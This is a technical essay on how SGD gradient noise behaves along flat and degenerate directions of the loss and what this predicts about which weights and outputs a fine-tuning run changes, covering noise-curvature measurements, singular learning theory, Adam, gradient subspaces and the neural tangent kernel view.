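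The gradient of one example's loss is ℓ′∇f, so there is noise along a direction only if ∇f has a component along it for some example. The first part of the Hessian, ℓ″∇f∇fᵀ (see the first section), is then positive along that direction too. The direction can still be flat if the second part, ℓ′∇²f, is negative along it and cancels the first. Papyan found that the second part produced most of the near-zero eigenvalues in his networks, so some flat directions in real networks probably have noise.

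### Measurements of noise against curvature

Xie and colleagues' measurements don't settle whether the flattest directions move. They found a correlation of up to 0.999 between noise and curvature, which seems to favour the view that flat directions don't move. On a data set about medieval manuscripts, the noise was 1.004 times H/B, and the relation held roughly even in a network with random weights. But their plot covers only curvatures between 0.0001 and 0.5, and a correlation can't show whether the noise reaches zero when the curvature does, because adding the same small amount of noise in every direction leaves the correlation unchanged.

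A high correlation between noise and curvature also doesn't prove that the relation is linear. If curvatures were spread evenly between zero and some maximum, and noise grew as curvature to the power 1.4, the correlation would still be 0.993.

Zhang and colleagues found powers of about that size. They start from a layer with weight matrix W that receives an input a. Swapping a training image for a similar one of the same class changes the input by Δa. The layer would respond to the original image in the same way if its weights changed by a ΔW that satisfies ΔW a = W Δa. So swapping examples has the same effect on the loss as a small move in weight space, and such a move changes an example's gradient by roughly that example's own Hessian, h, times the move. Squaring these changes and averaging them gives the noise:

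C ∝ average of h², whereas H = average of h

Suppose the curvature h in a sharp direction is 10 for every example, so the average of h² is 100. If a flatter direction has a curvature of 0.01 for every example, the average of h² is 0.0001, and the noise is a million times weaker than in the sharp direction. If its curvature is instead 10 for one example in a thousand and zero for the rest, the average curvature is still 0.01, but the average of h² is 0.1, and the noise is only a thousand times weaker. Zhang and colleagues prove that the noise grows as a power of average curvature between 1 and 2 at minima where no example's loss curves downwards. If the loss curves up for some examples and down for others, the average curvature can be zero even though the average of h² is not, so their formula also allows noise in a flat direction.

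In measurements within single fully connected layers of image classifiers, trained on data sets such as handwritten digits, the power-law exponent was close to 1 with squared loss. With log loss it was always above 1 and reached about 1.4. In a network with four hidden layers, the exponent was lower in layers closer to the output, so a whole network need not follow a single power law.

Log loss and squared loss give different results because they differ in which examples are sharp. Each example's Hessian has one dominant eigenvalue. Under log loss, the examples with the largest dominant eigenvalues also line up best with the sharp directions of the average loss, while under squared loss the size of the eigenvalue is unrelated to this alignment. Replacing every example's dominant eigenvalue with the average one lowered the power for log loss towards 1 and hardly changed the results for squared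 loss. Why log loss behaves this way is still unknown.

These fits are good evidence against simple proportionality under log loss, but they used only the 1,000 sharpest directions in each layer. They left out the flattest directions, which are the ones in dispute, because the numerical estimates there are unstable.

### Why flat directions fluctuate less

If noise grew as λ^1.4 even in the flattest directions, the long-run variance ηc/(2λ) would grow as λ^0.4. A direction 10,000 times flatter than another would then have about a fortieth of its variance. In 2021, Feng and Tu reported a pattern of this kind, in which the weights fluctuate less in flatter directions, and called it the inverse variance–flatness relation. Uniform noise would instead make the weights fluctuate more in flatter directions.

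*Why SGD is not Brownian Motion* (Ignashin, Radovskaya et al., 2026) explains the relation by time instead. Variance in flat directions approaches its long-run value slowly, so it is still small if measured too early. With noise equal to λ/B and η = 0.01, a direction with λ = 0.001 has only a fiftieth of the variance of one with λ = 10 after 1,000 steps, although the two variances will eventually be equal. The two explanations make nearly the same predictions for a short run. After several hundred thousand steps, the flat direction's variance would match the sharp direction's if this explanation is right, and would stay smaller if the power law holds.

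### Landscapes where SGD sticks

*Degeneracies are sticky for SGD* (Corlouer, 2024), a post on the AI Alignment Forum, examines the case where the curvature is exactly zero. Its models have one or two weights and multiply an input x by a polynomial Q(w). The target y is pure noise, so the best models have Q = 0, and the average loss is Q² up to constants. Where Q = 0, the gradient on one example is −xy∇Q. Since x and y both have variance 1, the noise covariance for a batch of size B is ∇Q∇Qᵀ/B, which equals the Hessian H divided by B. These models therefore have no residual noise in degenerate directions.

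| Average loss | Shape | What SGD did |
|---|---|---|
| (w + w₀)²(w − w₀)⁴ | Ordinary minimum at −w₀, degenerate one at w₀ | Nearly all runs left −w₀ for w₀ |
| (w − w₀)⁶(w + w₀)⁴ | Both minima degenerate, w₀ flatter | No run left −w₀ |
| (w₁² + w₂²)²w₁² | Level line w₁ = 0, curved across | Runs moved along the line towards the flatter origin |
| (w₁² + w₂²)²w₁⁴ | Level line w₁ = 0, no curvature across | Runs stopped at the line and stayed there |

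The escapes in the first landscape look like Kramers' problem, since the share of runs still at −w₀ fell exponentially. But batch size had only a small effect on the escape rate, whereas it appears in the exponent of the formula from Xie and colleagues. Large steps may explain this. Corlouer used a learning rate η of 0.01 and w₀ = 1.8. With the loss defined as ½(y − Qx)², the curvature λ at −w₀ is 16w₀⁴, or about 168, so ηλ is about 1.7, close to the stability limit of 2. The experiment is therefore probably better evidence about overshooting than about escapes caused by rare kicks from gradient noise.

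The third landscape also has no noise along the line, but the runs still moved along it. Noise pushed them off the line, where the loss slopes down towards the origin. This is the same drift as in the uv network. Ziyin, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Parameter Symmetry and Noise Equilibrium of Stochastic Gradient Descent*, prove that gradient noise causes this kind of systematic motion along degenerate directions that come from a symmetry of the network.

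The motion slows as the valley widens. The jitter has variance η/(2B), and the resulting drift reduces w₂ by about η²w₂³/B per step. With η = 0.01 and B = 20, going from w₂ = 2 to w₂ = 1 takes 75,000 steps, and going from 1 to 0.5 takes another 300,000. Corlouer ran 1,000 copies for 5,000 steps, and they approached the origin without reaching it.

Runs stay in place on an open floor only in the fourth landscape, where ∇Q is zero at every point of the line and every batch therefore gives a gradient of exactly zero. This suggests that weights stick along a degenerate direction when the directions around it are degenerate too. If even one of those directions is curved, jitter along it can move the weights.

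Corlouer acknowledges that the work covers only landscapes with one or two dimensions, models that are linear in the data (which excludes ReLU networks), and Gaussian data. Corlouer also notes that large language models are not usually trained until they converge and tend to stop near saddles. Another limit is that the models make C equal to H/B by construction, so the experiments show what follows from proportional noise but can't test whether real networks have it.

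### Measurements of wandering

Ignashin and colleagues reach the opposite conclusion, that the nearly flat directions keep spreading. They avoid the continuous approximation and ask how one SGD step changes the density P of a cloud of runs. Expanding the answer in powers of η and keeping the first two gives

Pₖ₊₁ = Pₖ + η∇·(Pₖ∇L) + (η²/2) Σᵢⱼ ∂²[(Cᵢⱼ + ∂ᵢL ∂ⱼL)Pₖ]/∂θᵢ∂θⱼ

The Fokker–Planck equation lacks only the term ∂ᵢL ∂ⱼL, the product of two slopes of the average loss. In a valley with constant curvature, this term produces the overshooting term that Schmid and Murray's equations also contain. On a level floor, the slopes are zero and the term vanishes. So the paper's main objection to Brownian motion makes no difference in the flattest directions. Both equations give a variance of kη²c there, so how far the parameters move in those directions depends on the size of c.

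The paper assumes that the noise in a direction is γ(λ + ε), where γ is a constant and ε is small. Starting from a single point, the variance after k steps is then

v = ηγ(λ + ε)[1 − (1 − 2ηλ + η²s)ᵏ]/(2λ − ηs)

where s is the average squared curvature across batches. In sharp directions, v soon levels off near ηγ/2, whatever the curvature. In nearly flat ones it grows by about η²γ(λ + ε) per step. If λ is exactly zero and ε is not, the growth never stops, and the flat direction overtakes the sharp ones after about 1/(2ηε) steps. For η = 0.01 and ε = 0.001, that is 50,000 steps.

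The paper introduces ε to keep the formula sensible where λ is slightly negative, but gives no measured value for it. The case for unlimited wandering therefore depends on the experiments.

Two of these experiments used networks small enough to compute the Hessian exactly. One was a 386-weight network that classified handwritten digits, and the other was a 960-weight transformer trained on Shakespeare's text to replace each letter with its neighbour in the alphabet. The researchers trained each network, refined it with full-batch gradient descent, and started many SGD runs from there (1,000 for the digit network). In both, most Hessian eigenvalues were near zero, while the largest was about 6 for the digit network and 217 for the transformer. The variance across runs levelled off in sharp directions and kept growing in flat ones. The formula predicted well how the variance differed between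 directions, but not its absolute size.

This is good evidence that flat directions keep spreading for longer than these runs lasted. It isn't evidence of residual noise, because the variance grows steadily at first even when ε is zero. At the text model's learning rate of 0.001, a direction with λ = 0.001 needs about 500,000 steps to approach its final spread, and the runs on digits lasted only about 1,100 steps. Some of the directions also had slightly negative curvature, which drives runs apart by itself.

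A third experiment used a transformer with 6.6 million weights, trained on Wikipedia text. The team could measure only the 20 sharpest directions. Across three learning rates from 0.001 to 0.01, the variance levelled off at a value roughly proportional to the learning rate, η. At the highest rate, the ordinary diffusion formula underestimated this value by about 23 per cent, while the discrete formula was within the measurement error. The team also found that the value was independent of curvature, but the 20 eigenvalues all lay between 46.5 and 55.8. Over that narrow range, the power of 1.4 that Zhang and colleagues found would change the variance by less than 8 per cent, so this test can't distinguish it from the linear rule.

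Under the idealised rule C ≈ H/B, γ equals 1/B. Each batch in this experiment has 32 passages of up to 256 tokens, and the language model predicts every token. Counting tokens as examples makes the batch size 8,192 and 1/B about 0.00012, which is fairly close to the measured γ values of 0.00015 and 0.00018. Counting passages instead gives 0.031, which is far too high. So the idealised rule roughly holds in the sharpest directions of this small language model.

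The theory of Ignashin and colleagues assumes that batches are drawn independently, unlike in ordinary training. When they drew batches without repeats for the digit network, this strongly reduced the spread between runs. The example with losses x and −x shows why. Each pass through the data uses both losses once, so the two kicks cancel and the weights return to where they started. Even if flat directions have residual noise, ordinary training may therefore wander much less than the formula predicts.

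### SGD as Bayesian sampling

Another group of researchers asks where the weights end up in the long run, and compares the answer with Bayesian statistics. A Bayesian begins with a prior, a probability for every setting of the weights before seeing any data, and multiplies it by the probability that each setting gives to the data. The result is the posterior. For log loss and N examples,

posterior ∝ prior × exp(−N L(θ))

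This posterior has the same form as the Gibbs distribution that SGD would reach if its noise were uniform. With noise variance c, the Gibbs distribution is exp(−2L/(ηc)), which matches the posterior if ηc = 2/N and the prior is flat. Mandt, Hoffman and Blei used this similarity to treat SGD with a constant learning rate as an approximate way to sample from the posterior.

SGD with its actual noise matches the posterior only loosely, even at an ordinary minimum. The posterior's variance along an eigendirection with eigenvalue λ is 1/(Nλ). For N = 10,000, that is 0.00001 where λ = 10 and 0.1 where λ = 0.001, while idealised SGD noise gives both directions the same variance. At a degenerate minimum the comparison fails, because λ is zero in some directions and 1/(Nλ) is infinite. The loss isn't quadratic along those directions, and the posterior's spread is limited only by higher-order terms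 or the prior.

Singular learning theory, which the statistician Sumio Watanabe developed for such models, replaces curvature with volume. Take the region around a minimum where the loss is within δ of its lowest value, and let V(δ) be the region's volume. As δ shrinks,

V(δ) ∝ δ^Λ

apart from a possible logarithmic factor. The exponent Λ is the local learning coefficient. If the loss is x², the region has a width proportional to δ^(1/2), so Λ is ½. If the loss is x⁴, Λ is ¼. Making δ 10,000 times smaller shrinks the first region a hundredfold and the second only tenfold. An ordinary minimum with d weights has Λ = d/2, and degeneracy lowers it.

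The posterior probability near a minimum is roughly proportional to N^(−Λ)exp(−NL). Among minima with equal loss, the most degenerate one therefore has a growing share of the posterior as data accumulate. With 10,000 examples, the x⁴ minimum has about ten times the weight of the x² minimum, and with 100 million examples it has about a hundred times the weight.

Corlouer compared this prediction with the SGD runs. In the landscape with an ordinary minimum, both SGD and the posterior moved to the degenerate one. In the landscape with two degenerate minima, the posterior moved to the flatter one, but the SGD runs that started at the other stayed there. On the line with no curvature across it, the posterior concentrated around the origin, but SGD stayed spread out. The posterior depends only on the volume of low-loss parameters, while where SGD ends up also depends on which regions it can reach.

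For real networks, researchers estimate Λ by sampling weights near the trained ones. *From Global to Local* (2025), a benchmark of sampling methods, suggests this is workable, because one method captured local features of the posterior in models with up to about 100 million weights. However, no theory guarantees that such samplers represent the whole posterior.

### Diffusion through a porous medium

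In *Almost Bayesian*, a paper for ICLR 2026, Hennick and De Baerdemacker (2025) try to restore the link between SGD and the posterior by accounting for how hard each region of parameter space is for SGD to reach. They compare late training to a particle diffusing through a sponge. The low-loss regions are the pores, and the particle spreads more slowly than it would in open water because it keeps running into walls and dead ends.

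In open water, the typical distance from the start grows as the square root of time. In the sponge model, it grows as

R ∝ t^(d/(2Λ))

The spectral dimension d describes how quickly the process reaches new places. The volume it has visited grows as t^(d/2). The authors argue that d can't exceed Λ in the long run, so the exponent is at most ½.

They then find that, in a region where Λ is roughly constant, the steady distribution is proportional to exp(−L/D) in suitable units. The diffusion coefficient D depends on Λ, on d and on the distance scale ξ used to average the motion. The posterior has the same form at a different temperature. SGD therefore samples a distorted posterior, with too much weight in the regions that are easy to reach.

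Measured distances do grow slowly. For a language model with 1 million weights, trained further on its original data, the exponent was 0.33, so ten times as many steps took the weights only 2.1 times as far. For one with 33 million weights it was 0.49, close to the 0.5 of ordinary diffusion. For the image classifier ResNet-18 it was 0.004, so the weights had almost stopped moving.

This confirms slow diffusion but is a weak test of the sponge picture. The researchers obtained d by multiplying the measured exponent by 2Λ, so the formula for R holds whenever the distance follows a power law. An ordinary valley can also produce slow diffusion. Suppose the number of eigenvalues above λ is proportional to λ^(−2/3), and the noise is λ/B. Then sharp directions stop spreading before flatter ones, and the total distance grows as t^(1/3) even though no direction is degenerate.

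The comparison with the posterior used many copies of a small network that separates two crescents of points. SGD favoured one cluster of solutions more than the posterior did. After the correction, the SGD and posterior probabilities for the clusters nearly matched. However, the researchers chose ξ by checking which values made the theory fit the SGD results, so the match is only encouraging evidence from one toy problem.

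The theory also assumes that, late in training, the diffusion coefficient is the same in every direction, including flat ones. One of its theorems explicitly requires equal diffusion along all degenerate directions. If the noise along those directions is zero, as in Corlouer's models, the shared coefficient is zero too and the weights would not diffuse. Hennick and De Baerdemacker acknowledge that a steady state may not exist, since label noise could keep the weights circulating.

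### Which results conflict

In Corlouer's toy models, where runs got stuck, every example's gradient vanishes along a degenerate direction. In the small trained networks of Ignashin and colleagues, where the weights spread, the directions were only nearly flat, so even noise strictly proportional to curvature would have spread the weights throughout the observed runs. Both results match the prediction kη²c, with c zero in the toy models and small in the trained networks.

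There are two real conflicts. The first concerns log loss, where Zhang and colleagues found that noise grows faster than curvature, while Xie and colleagues and Ignashin and colleagues treat the relation as linear. For fully connected layers, the evidence from Zhang and colleagues is stronger because they directly fitted the exponent relating noise to curvature over a wide range of curvatures. The second is between the porous-medium theory, which requires diffusion along degenerate directions, and any theory in which noise falls to zero as curvature does.

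Measuring the ratio c/λ as λ approaches zero would settle both. In a trained network, one would take directions of ever smaller positive curvature, project the gradients of individual examples onto each direction, and divide the variance of the projections by the curvature. The ratio stays constant if noise is proportional to curvature, and falls towards zero if noise follows a higher power of curvature. If residual noise remains, the ratio rises without limit, and c levels off at a value that gives ε.

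The networks with 386 and 960 weights are small enough for this today. In a large model, finding the flattest eigendirections is much harder, because the usual methods find the extremes of the spectrum and the flat directions are crowded in the middle. But the test doesn't need exact eigendirections, because one can compute the curvature and the noise along any direction without building either matrix. Directions that a symmetry makes exactly flat are known in advance, and they would serve as a check, since the noise along them should be zero.

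## What the theory predicts a fine-tuning run will change

Most fine-tuning runs end long before the weights reach their long-run spread in the flatter directions. So to predict what a run will change, we need to know how far the weights travel in a given number of steps. The diffusion equation gives this distance along each eigendirection if the fine-tuning loss is roughly quadratic over the region the run covers.

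### Movement along one direction

Take an eigendirection with curvature λ, and let δ be the distance along it from the pretrained weights to the new optimum. Without noise, each SGD step covers a fraction ηλ of the remaining distance. After n steps a fraction (1 − ηλ)ⁿ remains, which is close to e^(−ηλn) when ηλ is small. The average movement, or signal, is therefore

signal = δ(1 − e^(−ηλn))

Meanwhile the noise spreads the runs out. The first section's equation for the variance, dv/dt = −2λv + ηc, starts here from v = 0 and runs for a time t = ηn. With the idealised noise c = λ/B, its solution is

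noise variance = (η/2B)(1 − e^(−2ηλn))

The table shows the results for a learning rate of 0.01, a batch size of 32, 1,000 steps and δ = 1.

| Curvature λ | Signal | Standard deviation of the noise | Fall in loss due to the signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.00 | 0.0125 | 5.0 |
| 0.1 | 0.63 | 0.0116 | 0.043 |
| 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.0018 | 0.00001 |

The sharpest direction covers about two thirds of its distance in the first ten steps. The middle direction takes the whole run to cover the same fraction, and the flattest would take about 100,000 steps.

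Predicting how far a direction will move requires the gradient as well as the curvature, because sharp directions do not always move most. The table gives every direction the same distance δ to travel, but before the run we can measure the slope, g = λδ. Substituting g/λ for δ makes the signal g(1 − e^(−ηλn))/λ. If all three directions start with the same slope, the signals from sharpest to flattest are 0.1g, 6.3g and 9.95g, so the flattest direction moves about 100 times as far as the sharpest. This formula also works for negative curvature, which is common at the start of fine-tuning. With λ = −0.1, the signal is 17g, because the slope gets steeper as the weights move.

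In nearly flat directions, the ratio of signal to noise is approximately δ√(λnB), where nB is the number of examples the run has processed, here 32,000. The signal is larger than the noise only if ½λδ², the most that moving in that direction could lower the loss, exceeds 1/(2nB), or about 0.000016. Below that level, which way the weights move is mostly chance. *Limitations of SGD for Multi-Index Models Beyond Statistical Queries* (2026) studies a similar situation in training from scratch. It suggests that SGD behaves roughly like a random walk with no preferred direction where the loss is too flat, though this is hard to prove because the noise depends on the data and changes as the weights move.

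Small random movements add up when there are many flat directions. Suppose a model has a million directions with λ = 0.001 and no signal. Noise moves the weights a total squared distance of about 3.1, which is more than three times the squared distance the signal moves them in the sharpest direction. This random movement raises the loss by only about 0.0015, while the movement in the sharpest direction lowers it by 5. The total distance between the weights before and after fine-tuning is therefore a poor measure of how much the model has learned.

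These figures are rough. They assume that noise is proportional to curvature, which is doubtful in the flattest directions. They also leave out the finite-step corrections, which are small here because ηλ is at most 0.1.

### Weights that the new data do not use

The curvature in these formulas is the curvature of the fine-tuning loss. Suppose a company takes a model that can write French and fine-tunes it on legal questions in English. Some directions may be sharp for the loss on French text and flat for the loss on the legal questions. The run uses no French text, so nothing in the training loss keeps the weights from moving along those directions.

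If 1,000 of the million flat directions have a curvature of 10 for the loss on French, the noise in the example raises that loss by about 0.015, which is ten times the rise in the fine-tuning loss.

Some weights don't move because their gradient is zero on every fine-tuning example. A batch gradient is an average over examples, so it is also zero for these weights, and they get neither signal nor noise. A gradient that only averages to zero over all the examples doesn't guarantee that a weight stays fixed, because single batches can still move it, as with the losses x and −x in the last section.

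A ReLU unit that outputs zero on every fine-tuning example meets this condition. Its incoming weights get zero gradient because a small change in them leaves the output at zero, and its outgoing weights get zero gradient because they multiply zero. So SGD alone doesn't change the weights of units that the new data never activate, however long the run lasts.

The gradient has to stay at zero throughout the run, though. If changes in earlier layers make the unit active on some example, its weights start to move. Exact zeros may also be uncommon in language models, because many use smooth activation functions that rarely output exactly zero. A clearer case is the list of numbers that represents a word at a language model's input. Those numbers get no gradient if the word never appears in the fine-tuning data, unless the model also uses them to score possible next words. In that case they do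 get one, because raising the score of any other word lowers the probability of the correct one.

Weight decay can shrink unused weights, but only slowly. In its usual form, it multiplies every weight by 1 − ηw at each step, where η is the learning rate and w is the decay setting. With η = 10⁻⁵ and w = 0.1, each step removes a millionth of the weight, so 1,000 steps remove about 0.1 per cent. Halving an unused weight would take about 690,000 steps.

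### Directions are not weights

An eigendirection usually mixes many weights, so a prediction about directions doesn't directly identify which weights will change. Suppose a model has two weights, a and b, and the loss depends only on their sum. Moving along the sharp direction increases both equally, and moving along the flat direction increases one while decreasing the other. If SGD moves the model by 1 along the sharp direction, each weight changes by about 0.71.

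We could describe the same model in rotated coordinates, s = (a + b)/√2 and d = (a − b)/√2. Then s changes by 1 and d doesn't change. SGD follows the same path either way because the gradient rotates with the coordinates. The model's outputs are also identical, but both weights change in the first description and only one changes in the second.

To predict the movement of one actual weight, we have to add up the contributions of all the eigendirections. If uᵢⱼ is the component of direction i along weight j, then

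average movement of weight j = Σᵢ uᵢⱼ × signalᵢ

noise variance of weight j = Σᵢ uᵢⱼ² × (noise variance)ᵢ

Suppose a model has a million weights and the sharp direction with λ = 10 involves all of them equally. A movement of 1 along that direction changes each weight by only 0.001, while the noise in the flat directions changes each weight by about 0.0018. Ranking the weights by how much they changed would therefore mostly reflect the noise, even though the movement along the sharp direction accounts for nearly all the change in the loss. Averaging the changes over 100 runs with different random batches would reduce the noise to about 0.00018 per weight, well below the 0.001 change from the sharp direction.

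### How Adam makes single weights matter

Unlike SGD, Adam divides each weight's gradient by its typical size. Suppose two weights have steady gradients of 1 and 0.01. SGD moves the first weight 100 times as far as the second, while Adam moves both by about η at each step. Because Adam rescales the gradient weight by weight, rotating the coordinates would change its path, but not SGD's.

Malladi and colleagues work out a simple case for RMSprop, a close relative of Adam, in which the average gradient ḡ stays constant and the gradient noise has a standard deviation σ much larger than ḡ. After k steps, each weight has moved by an average of kηḡ/σ, with a variance of kη², which doesn't depend on the size of the gradient.

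With η = 10⁻⁵ and k = 1,000, the movement due to noise has a standard deviation of about 0.0003 for every such weight. A weight whose average gradient is a tenth the size of its gradient noise moves by 0.001 on average, whether its gradients are around 1 or 0.0001. So under Adam, the weights that move furthest should be those whose gradients have the most consistent sign across batches, not necessarily those with the largest gradients.

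Adam also makes the difference between a zero gradient and a tiny one more important. A weight with a gradient of exactly zero still moves only through weight decay, but one with tiny gradients takes steps of ordinary size, unless the gradients are so small that the constant Adam adds to prevent division by zero, often 10⁻⁸, becomes significant.

If only one batch late in a long run gives a weight a nonzero gradient, Adam with the common settings β₁ = 0.9 and β₂ = 0.999 moves that weight by a total of about 32η over the following steps, because its running averages respond to the gradient at different speeds. The total is nearly the same for a gradient of 1 as for one of 0.0001. Rare examples can therefore move weights that SGD would barely change.

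How much an unused weight shrinks depends on how Adam applies weight decay. The usual variant, AdamW, applies it separately from the gradient, which shrinks the weight by the 0.1 per cent calculated above. If an engineer adds the decay to the gradient instead, Adam rescales it too. An unused weight then moves towards zero by about η per step, or 0.01 over 1,000 steps, which would halve a weight that started at 0.02.

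### Does learning happen in a few sharp directions?

A simple shortcut for predicting what fine-tuning will change would be to follow the gradient. *Gradient Descent Happens in a Tiny Subspace* (Gur-Ari, Roberts and Dyer, 2018) measured the gradient in image classifiers during SGD training. After a short period, almost all of it lay in the space spanned by the k sharpest eigendirections, where k is the number of classes. For a ten-class task, that is ten directions out of thousands or millions. This space changed little over hundreds of steps or more, whereas the space spanned by the next ten directions changed quickly.

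To first order, a gradient step lowers the loss by the learning rate η times the squared length of the gradient. If nearly all of that length lies in ten directions, a step restricted to those directions should lower the loss almost as much. Gur-Ari and colleagues suggested that learning may happen mostly in those directions. In their toy model, which separates two clusters, each shrunk to a single point, this is exactly true because the loss doesn't depend on any other direction. If it were true of large networks, we could predict most of what fine-tuning learns from a handful of directions.

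In *Does SGD Really Happen in Tiny Subspaces?*, Song, Ahn and Yun (2024) tested the idea directly. They trained small networks on 5,000 handwritten digits, 5,000 photographs and 1,000 sentences from film reviews. Once the gradient lay almost entirely in the k sharpest directions, they switched to one of two modified versions of SGD. The first kept only the part of each update in those directions, and the second removed that part. In the first version, they recalculated the sharpest directions at every step.

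When training used only the sharp part of each update, the loss stopped falling and eventually rose slowly. Training with only the rest reduced the loss as fast as ordinary SGD, even though it discarded most of each update. The switch came when training accuracy was only about 53 per cent on the photographs and 69 per cent on the sentences, so the networks still had plenty to learn.

Gradient noise explains most of the gradient's share in the sharp directions. When Song and colleagues switched from SGD to full-batch descent at a small learning rate, that share fell almost to zero, and it returned when they switched back. Yet the two methods followed nearly the same path through weight space.

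A parameter can have most of the gradient and still contribute less to the loss than another parameter. Suppose a model with loss ½(1000x² + y²) is trained on two examples whose losses differ from it by +100xy and −100xy. At x = 0.01 and y = 0.5, the slopes are 10 and 0.5, so almost the whole gradient points along x. But x contributes only 0.05 to the loss, while y contributes 0.125. The large slope along x comes from a small random displacement in a sharp direction. SGD keeps correcting such displacements while its noise creates new ones.

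Deng, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Suspicious Alignment of SGD*, calculate when an update restricted to some of the directions lowers the loss. Along one direction, with displacement x and noise variance c, the average loss falls only if

η < 2λx²/(λ²x² + c)

In the two-weight example, the limit is about 0.00008 for the sharp direction and 0.4 for the flat one. Song and colleagues used a learning rate between the two, 0.0001. An update along x alone therefore raises the average loss from 0.05 to 0.053, while an update along y alone lowers it by 0.000025. The decrease along y is tiny, but it continues at nearly the same rate for thousands of steps, while the loss along x only fluctuates.

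Deng and colleagues also derive the long-run share of the gradient in the sharp directions, which depends on how the noise varies across directions. For ten directions with a curvature of 10 and a million with a curvature of 0.001, their formula gives a share of about 9 per cent if the noise is equal in all directions, and 99.9 per cent if it is proportional to curvature. SGD's uneven noise can therefore concentrate the gradient in the sharp directions even when there are vastly more flat ones.

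The analysis explains the experiments well, but only for a quadratic loss with a fixed noise covariance. Several of its theorems also assume that the number of sharp directions grows in proportion to the number of weights, but real classifiers have about as many sharp directions as classes, regardless of network size. The analysis also isn't fully independent support, since Song co-wrote both papers.

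Other work confirms that the part of the update along the sharpest directions and the part outside them have different effects. In *BSFA* (2025), scaling the part outside the sharpest directions markedly changed training speed, while scaling the sharp part mainly affected stability. *Accelerating Neural Network Training Along Sharp and Flat Directions* (2025) reports that networks trained without the sharp part from the start often matched ordinary SGD's accuracy, but their loss often diverged early at larger learning rates.

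*Understanding Gradient Descent through the Training Jacobian* (2024) found that a network could not learn when training was confined to the "bulk" of weight space. This seems to contradict the account above, but "bulk" in that paper means the directions in which a change to the starting weights passes through training almost unaltered, not the directions of low curvature. Training worked nearly as well as usual when restricted to either of two other sets of directions, one with about 750 dimensions and the other with about 1,000.

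I think Song and colleagues make the stronger case for training that is already under way. Their experiments don't cover the first steps of fine-tuning, when the new optimum may be some distance away in sharp directions too. If it is, the first few dozen steps can make real progress in those directions, as in the first row of the table. After that, the progress comes from directions of moderate or low curvature. Directions outside the ten sharpest aren't necessarily flat, and with η = 0.01, the parameters are still moving steadily along a direction with λ = 0.1 when a 1,000-step run ends.

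Adam moves parameters further along flat directions, relative to sharp ones, than SGD does. Song and colleagues measured Adam's effective learning rate, which is the movement along a component of the gradient divided by the size of that component. For a small transformer trained on full batches, Adam without momentum had an average effective rate of 0.03 in the sharp directions and 0.47 in the rest. Plain gradient descent has the same rate in both. The SGD formula therefore probably underestimates how far Adam moves parameters along flat directions relative to sharp ones.

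### The kernel view

If fine-tuning makes only small changes, we may be able to predict a model's new outputs without working out which weights or eigendirections move. Suppose the model has one output f, and SGD takes a step on a training input z′. The step changes the weights by −ηℓ′∇f(z′), where ℓ′ is the slope of the loss with respect to the output. To first order, the output on any other input z changes by

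−ηℓ′K(z, z′), where K(z, z′) = ∇f(z)·∇f(z′)

The function K, called the neural tangent kernel, measures how much the gradients for two inputs point the same way. Suppose K is 100 between a training input and itself, 50 between that input and a similar question, and 0 between that input and an unrelated question. If a gradient step on the training input raises its output by 0.1, the step also raises the output on the similar question by 0.05 and leaves the output on the unrelated question unchanged.

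Malladi, Wettig and colleagues (2022), in *A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, say that a run shows kernel behaviour if it meets two conditions:

1. The change in the output is close to the first-order estimate.
2. The gradients ∇f stay close to their values at the pretrained weights.

The kernel then stays nearly fixed during fine-tuning, so the pretrained model's gradients, together with the training data and settings, nearly determine the outcome. For squared loss, the connection with the movement formula is exact if ∇f never changes. The loss is then quadratic in the weights. To get the nonzero eigenvalues of its Hessian, take the table of kernel values for all pairs of training examples and divide its nonzero eigenvalues by the number of examples.

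This also limits how the weights can change. With 32 examples and one output, every SGD step is a combination of the same 32 gradients. A model with more than 100 million weights can then move in at most 32 independent directions, and noise can't add others. Most of the weights may still change slightly, because each direction can involve all of them.

The kernel for SGD doesn't depend on the choice of coordinates, since rotating them leaves every dot product unchanged. For Adam, Malladi and colleagues derive a kernel that uses only the signs of the training example's gradient: K(z, z′) = ∇f(z)·sign(∇f(z′)). It applies early in training, when they approximate Adam by a method that moves every weight by η in the direction that lowers the loss. This kernel does depend on the coordinates, as in the previous examples, because it takes the sign of each weight's gradient separately.

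LoRA is a popular fine-tuning method that freezes the original weights and trains a product of two small matrices added to each weight matrix. It has been proved that if ordinary SGD fine-tuning shows kernel behaviour, LoRA with large enough matrices very probably has almost the same kernel. The two methods change entirely different parameters but should produce nearly the same change in the model's outputs. We may therefore be able to predict changes in behaviour even when we can't say which weights are responsible for them.

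### When the kernel view fails

Malladi and colleagues tested the kernel view on 14 language tasks using RoBERTa-base, a model trained to fill in missing words. They rewrote each task as a fill-in-the-blank exercise. For example, they added "It was" and a blank to a film review, then compared the model's scores for "great" and "terrible". They used 16 or 64 training examples per class and repeated each test with five random selections of examples.

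The kernel predictor uses only the pretrained model's gradients to learn the task. The table compares its accuracy with that of SGD fine-tuning on four of the tasks, with 64 examples per class.

| Task | Fine-tuned accuracy (%) | Kernel accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Is a film review positive? | 89.7 | 89.2 |
| What is a news article about? | 86.8 | 85.6 |
| Does one sentence follow from another? (SNLI) | 77.3 | 65.5 |
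| What type of answer does a question need? | 93.2 | 77.8 |

The kernel consistently performed nearly as well as fine-tuning on 12 of the 14 tasks, but fine-tuning consistently showed kernel behaviour on only 8. The difference matters because the kernel can solve a task in a different way from fine-tuning. On news topics, the kernel worked well, but fine-tuning with Adam did not show kernel behaviour. The researchers think this is because the learning rate that gave the best accuracy was too large for the first-order estimate to hold.

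Without a prompt, fine-tuning has to train a new output layer, and the kernel's accuracy fell further behind fine-tuning's. On some tasks the gap was only 3 percentage points with a prompt but up to 16 without one. The theory's explanation is that when a task resembles pretraining and the model is already fairly good at it, the errors are small and so are the changes needed to correct them. Malladi and colleagues prove that fine-tuning then shows kernel behaviour in the limit of very wide networks, provided that wider pretrained models come ever closer to solving the task without fine-tuning.

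They suspect that poor prompts caused most of the failures. For the question-type task, the prompt was only a blank and a colon before the question, which gives little indication of the task. For SNLI, putting "Maybe" between two sentences often made the text ungrammatical. This explanation is plausible, but some results don't fit it neatly. The kernel failed on SNLI even though the pretrained model did much better than chance there. It could solve another task about whether one sentence follows from another, even though the pretrained model was close to chance on it.

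The tests for kernel behaviour were also lenient. The first-order estimate passed if it recovered half of the improvement from fine-tuning, and the gradients counted as fixed if the average relative change in the kernel was below 2. A run could pass both tests and still differ substantially from the kernel's prediction. The researchers say they chose the thresholds by hand.

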